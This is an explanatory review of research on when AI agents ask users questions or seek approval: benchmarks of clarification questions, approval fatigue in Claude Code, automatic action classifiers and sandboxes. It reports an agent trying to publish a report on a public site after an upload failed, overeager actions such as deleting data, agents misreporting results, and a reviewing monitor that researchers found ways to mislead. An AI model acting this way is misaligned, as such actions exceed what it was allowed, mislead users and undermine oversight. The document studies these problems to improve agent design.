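CHAP is a design, and there is no evidence yet that it helps anyone. Two versions of the software pass the same technical tests, which shows that the messages work but not that people make better decisions with them. Shahid and colleagues call for pilots and comparative studies, and they note that the protocol can't protect against a person who approves something without reading it.

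### OpenAI's rules for its agents

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires an agent and its user to share a "scope of autonomy". The scope covers what the agent may do, what it may spend or change along the way, and when it must pause. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The agent proposes flights, a hotel near Canary Wharf, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit, and asks the user to confirm. It can then make the bookings without asking about each one. It must ask again before exceeding the scope, even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest.

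An agent can avoid some questions by choosing a reversible action. For example, when a user wants old promotional emails deleted, the agent can offer to archive them instead, so that the user can recover anything it misjudged. In a shop that lets customers put orders on hold, an agent could similarly put the lamp and the desk on hold.

OpenAI also wants its models to assume ordinary preferences and avoid trivial questions, warning that asking for many small confirmations "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests." All of this describes intended behaviour, so it isn't evidence of what the models do.

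The rules become stricter when an agent can spend money or read private messages. According to OpenAI's *o3 CUA system card* (May 2025), the company's browser agent asks for confirmation before completing a transaction, requires the user to watch while it works on sites such as email services, and refuses the riskiest tasks. For some long-running work, OpenAI uses a separate monitor that reviews everything the agent has done so far. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

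### Missing and needless questions

An agent can fail to ask something it needs to know, or ask something that makes no difference. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) combines the two in one score:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P (precision) is the share of the agent's questions that address a real obstacle, and R (recall) is the share of obstacles that its questions resolve. The score lowers the ranking of agents that ask about everything, but it can also rank the wrong agent higher. On a task with two obstacles, an agent that asks one good question and misses the other obstacle scores 0.67, while an agent that resolves both but also asks four needless questions scores 0.50. If the missed obstacle was which order to cancel, most users would surely prefer the second agent.

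Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measure how much each question is worth. Their 43 tasks involve planning, such as routing vehicles. A person or a simulated user holds facts that the agent's records lack. For each fact, software calculates:

Δ = min max{ℓ(x without the fact), ℓ(x with the fact)}

Here x is a plan, and ℓ is its loss, from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that can't be carried out. The formula picks the plan with the smallest worst-case loss. If Δ is zero, one plan is best whether or not the fact is true, so asking about it is pointless. In one task, the requirement that vehicle 1 be back by 10:00 affects which plan is best, but a 10:40 deadline for vehicle 2 does not.

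For the two orders, suppose cancelling one the user wanted to keep is a harm of 1 and leaving both open is a harm of 0.2. The safest plan is to cancel neither, so Δ is 0.2. By the worst-case standard, asking the user is worthwhile if the harm of interrupting them is less than 0.2.

Tang and colleagues tested four frontier models with a simulated user. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan, only slightly more than the 32–41% they uncovered of similar-sounding facts that didn't. Their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when the models had all the facts from the start.

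The test is harsher than ordinary use in one way, because the simulated user answers only questions about specific things. If asked "Any other constraints?", a real user might well reply, "Yes, the driver has to be home by ten," but the simulated user gives no useful answer.

Real users can also leave out the fact that would correct a wrong plan. In 79 sessions with 19 people, 43% of replies to a wrong plan omitted it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. Someone whose desk has just disappeared might write "No, that's wrong" and not mention the lamp. After up to two revisions, though, only 7.6% of the plans in these sessions were still unworkable, so the omissions were mostly a nuisance. Revising a plan can't help in the same way when the agent has already cancelled something.

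### More questions don't help much

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 tasks in a web browser. Simulated users of different ages and backgrounds put each task in their own words, often leaving something out. Average completion fell from 69% with the original instructions to 44% with the simulated users' versions.

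The agents asked 609 questions, fewer than one for every four runs. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already said, though some of these may have been sensible checks before an important step. The remaining 23% weren't about any requirement.

Li and colleagues then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Its completion rate on the users' requests changed little, from 43.4% to 42.1%. When it had the full original instructions for tasks such as sending a message, requiring a question lowered completion from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated users replied with new constraints. These scores may overstate the drop, since the test still judged the agent against the original instructions.

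*Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that could ask about rules they would need in later sessions. Requiring a question raised the rate to about one question per session for seven of eight models, but did not make their questions better targeted. In *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked most often, but models that asked more selectively gained more from each question.

Most of the losses in the browser tests would have remained even if the agent had asked better questions. In about 60% of the cases where a user's own wording lowered the score, the agent acted on what the user had said and got it wrong. Only 17% came purely from requirements that the user never mentioned. In another 11%, the user had asked the agent to stop first, for example so they could review a draft, and the test counted stopping as a failure. Customer service tests that count every transfer against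 the agent have the same flaw.

### Rules the agent doesn't know about

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of missing information do the most damage. They took 48 computer tasks and made the goal, context or constraints vague or absent. Five models ran each version in four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, for 20,160 runs in all.

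| Information | Tasks completed | Completed without breaking a rule | Estimate if the agents' questions had led to full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these tests. For the last column, whenever an agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues replaced that run's result with the agent's average result on the complete version. This is generous, because a user's answer might fill only one of several gaps.

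The agents often couldn't finish when the goal was missing, and some asked, but with a constraint missing they finished as often as usual and broke the unstated rule every time. Users often leave out such rules because they seem obvious, though blaming an agent for breaking a rule it never received is a little unfair.

In the shopping example, an agent that finds two orders can tell that it needs more information. But if the user would never give up the desk's sale price, nothing in the account shows that, so the agent is unlikely to ask about it. A confirmation that mentions the price would remind the user. This seems to me a better reason to confirm irreversible actions than the agent's uncertainty, because it applies even when the agent is sure.

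The harness also strongly affected how often agents asked. With the same models, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5–10.7% in the other three, averaged over the incomplete versions. A company can therefore change how often its agent asks by changing only the harness.

### How often users step in

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* summarizes Anthropic's data on how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, though The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that they still let more than 90% of steps run without intervening.

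With experience, people seem to move from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is reasonable for code, where a programmer can often restore an earlier version. It would work badly for orders, because the item may already be gone by the time the user interrupts.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports that about 35% of Claude Code's stops were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague request. These figures don't measure whether the agent asks about the right things.

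### Approval fatigue

A coding agent can also ask for permission before each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem with this *approval fatigue*, meaning that after enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show that users review carelessly, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for its own coding agent approves about 99%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which is more informative. Users can judge a plan because it describes what the agent intends to do, but many can't judge a line of code. They may also reject plans simply because they want changes, so the two rates aren't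 directly comparable.

Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one request for permission showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for.

| | Dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Automatic classifier | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |
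| Blocked by the classifier only | 800 |
| Blocked by the tester only | 6 |

If the company had used the classifier and then asked a person about everything it let through, the person would have caught 6 of the remaining 116 commands. That would have raised the combined catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because a second check adds little if the person rarely refuses.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason they did so badly, because they missed more than four fifths even at the start. They may not have understood the commands, or not have cared much about a test environment where they had nothing to lose. People who click quickly also get through more requests, so the later figure may be lower partly because more of the people still being asked were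 quick clickers.

Anthropic had a stake in the result because it was about to make the classifier the default. The experiment also doesn't show how many harmless commands the classifier would block. Still, people would have to be several times more careful with their own projects to close the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

Results from real sessions are similar but less clear. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

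Constant requests for approval also lead people to switch the checks off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About 43% had a rule that let the agent run any command starting with a given word, such as "python". Since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, such a rule permits almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had the same kind of rule.

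### Limiting what the agent can do

A company or user can instead decide in advance what the agent can do. Coding agents often run in a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of the computer where they can change certain files but can't reach the internet or anything else. The agent doesn't need to ask before acting inside the sandbox, because its actions there can do only limited damage.

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes this approach for Codex, the company's coding agent: everyday actions go ahead inside the boundary, and riskier ones stop for review. Since April 2026, a second agent can do most of the reviewing. It sees the proposed action and the user's request, and decides whether to allow it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

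- 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 crossed the boundary, and the reviewing agent approved 713 of them.
- It refused 7. In 4 of these cases, Codex found a safer way to continue, and in 3 it stopped and asked the user.

With manual approval, the user would have had 720 interruptions instead of 3. Most of the reduction from 10,000 to 3 comes from the sandbox, which eliminates 9,280 requests that someone would otherwise have to judge. This is probably why OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide tells companies that get too many requests to fix the boundary first.

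The reviewing agent misses some overeager behaviour, such as weakening security settings or deleting data. In tests on invented cases, it caught 90.3%. It also doesn't monitor what happens inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead it.

Anthropic's classifier works similarly. In one case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this and asked the user what to do. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This returns the hardest decisions to users, who missed most of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Users may read requests more carefully when they are rare and come after a series of blocked actions, but the experiment didn't test this.

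Anthropic made this mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new ability. They also suit programming better than errands, since an agent can write code in a closed-off folder but can't cancel an order without connecting to the shop.

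Limits can still help with errands by capping the loss from a misunderstanding. The user could allow the agent to cancel orders up to $100 and require approval above that. The agent could then never cancel the desk by mistake, just as a support bot with a closed list of actions can't issue a refund that isn't on it. It could still cancel the lamp when the user meant the desk, because the wrong order can fall within its permissions. Only a question or a confirmation can prevent such a misunderstanding.

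### Which older findings still apply

Much of the early case for restricting input rested on poor speech recognition. That is no reason to make people who type their requests choose from a menu. Speech recognition has improved but still makes errors, so a voice assistant should still read an account number back.

Users of a general-purpose assistant mostly avoid the unknown categories of phone menus, because they have no departments to choose from. But like the electronics customers who said "Hello?" to an open prompt, users of an agent often don't know what it can do. They may not realise that it can cancel an order, or that it can do so without asking. Stating the plan and its limits at the start, as in OpenAI's London example, should help, though the phone experiments didn't test anything like it.

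**Unnoticed errors** remain a problem, and they do more harm when an agent can spend money or delete files. In the browser tests, the simulated users believed that 56% of the failed action tasks were done, but only 27% after seeing what had changed on the site. Some of these were cases where the agent had rightly stopped at the user's request, but the agents also misreported results. An agent that says it has cancelled the lamp order should therefore show the shop's own list of open orders so the user can check.

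A general-purpose assistant has no operators or queue, so it hands over to the user. It should avoid doing so needlessly because the user's attention is limited, and each needless request may leave the user less careful with the next one. A company pays its operators by the hour but doesn't pay users for their attention, so it may notice that it has asked too much only when users turn the requests off.

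People in the chatbot experiments also disliked the risk of having to start again with someone else. A general-purpose assistant creates this risk when it refers a user to a shop, because the shop's employee knows nothing about the conversation. The assistant can't move the user up the queue either, so the most it can do is write a short summary for the user to read out or paste.
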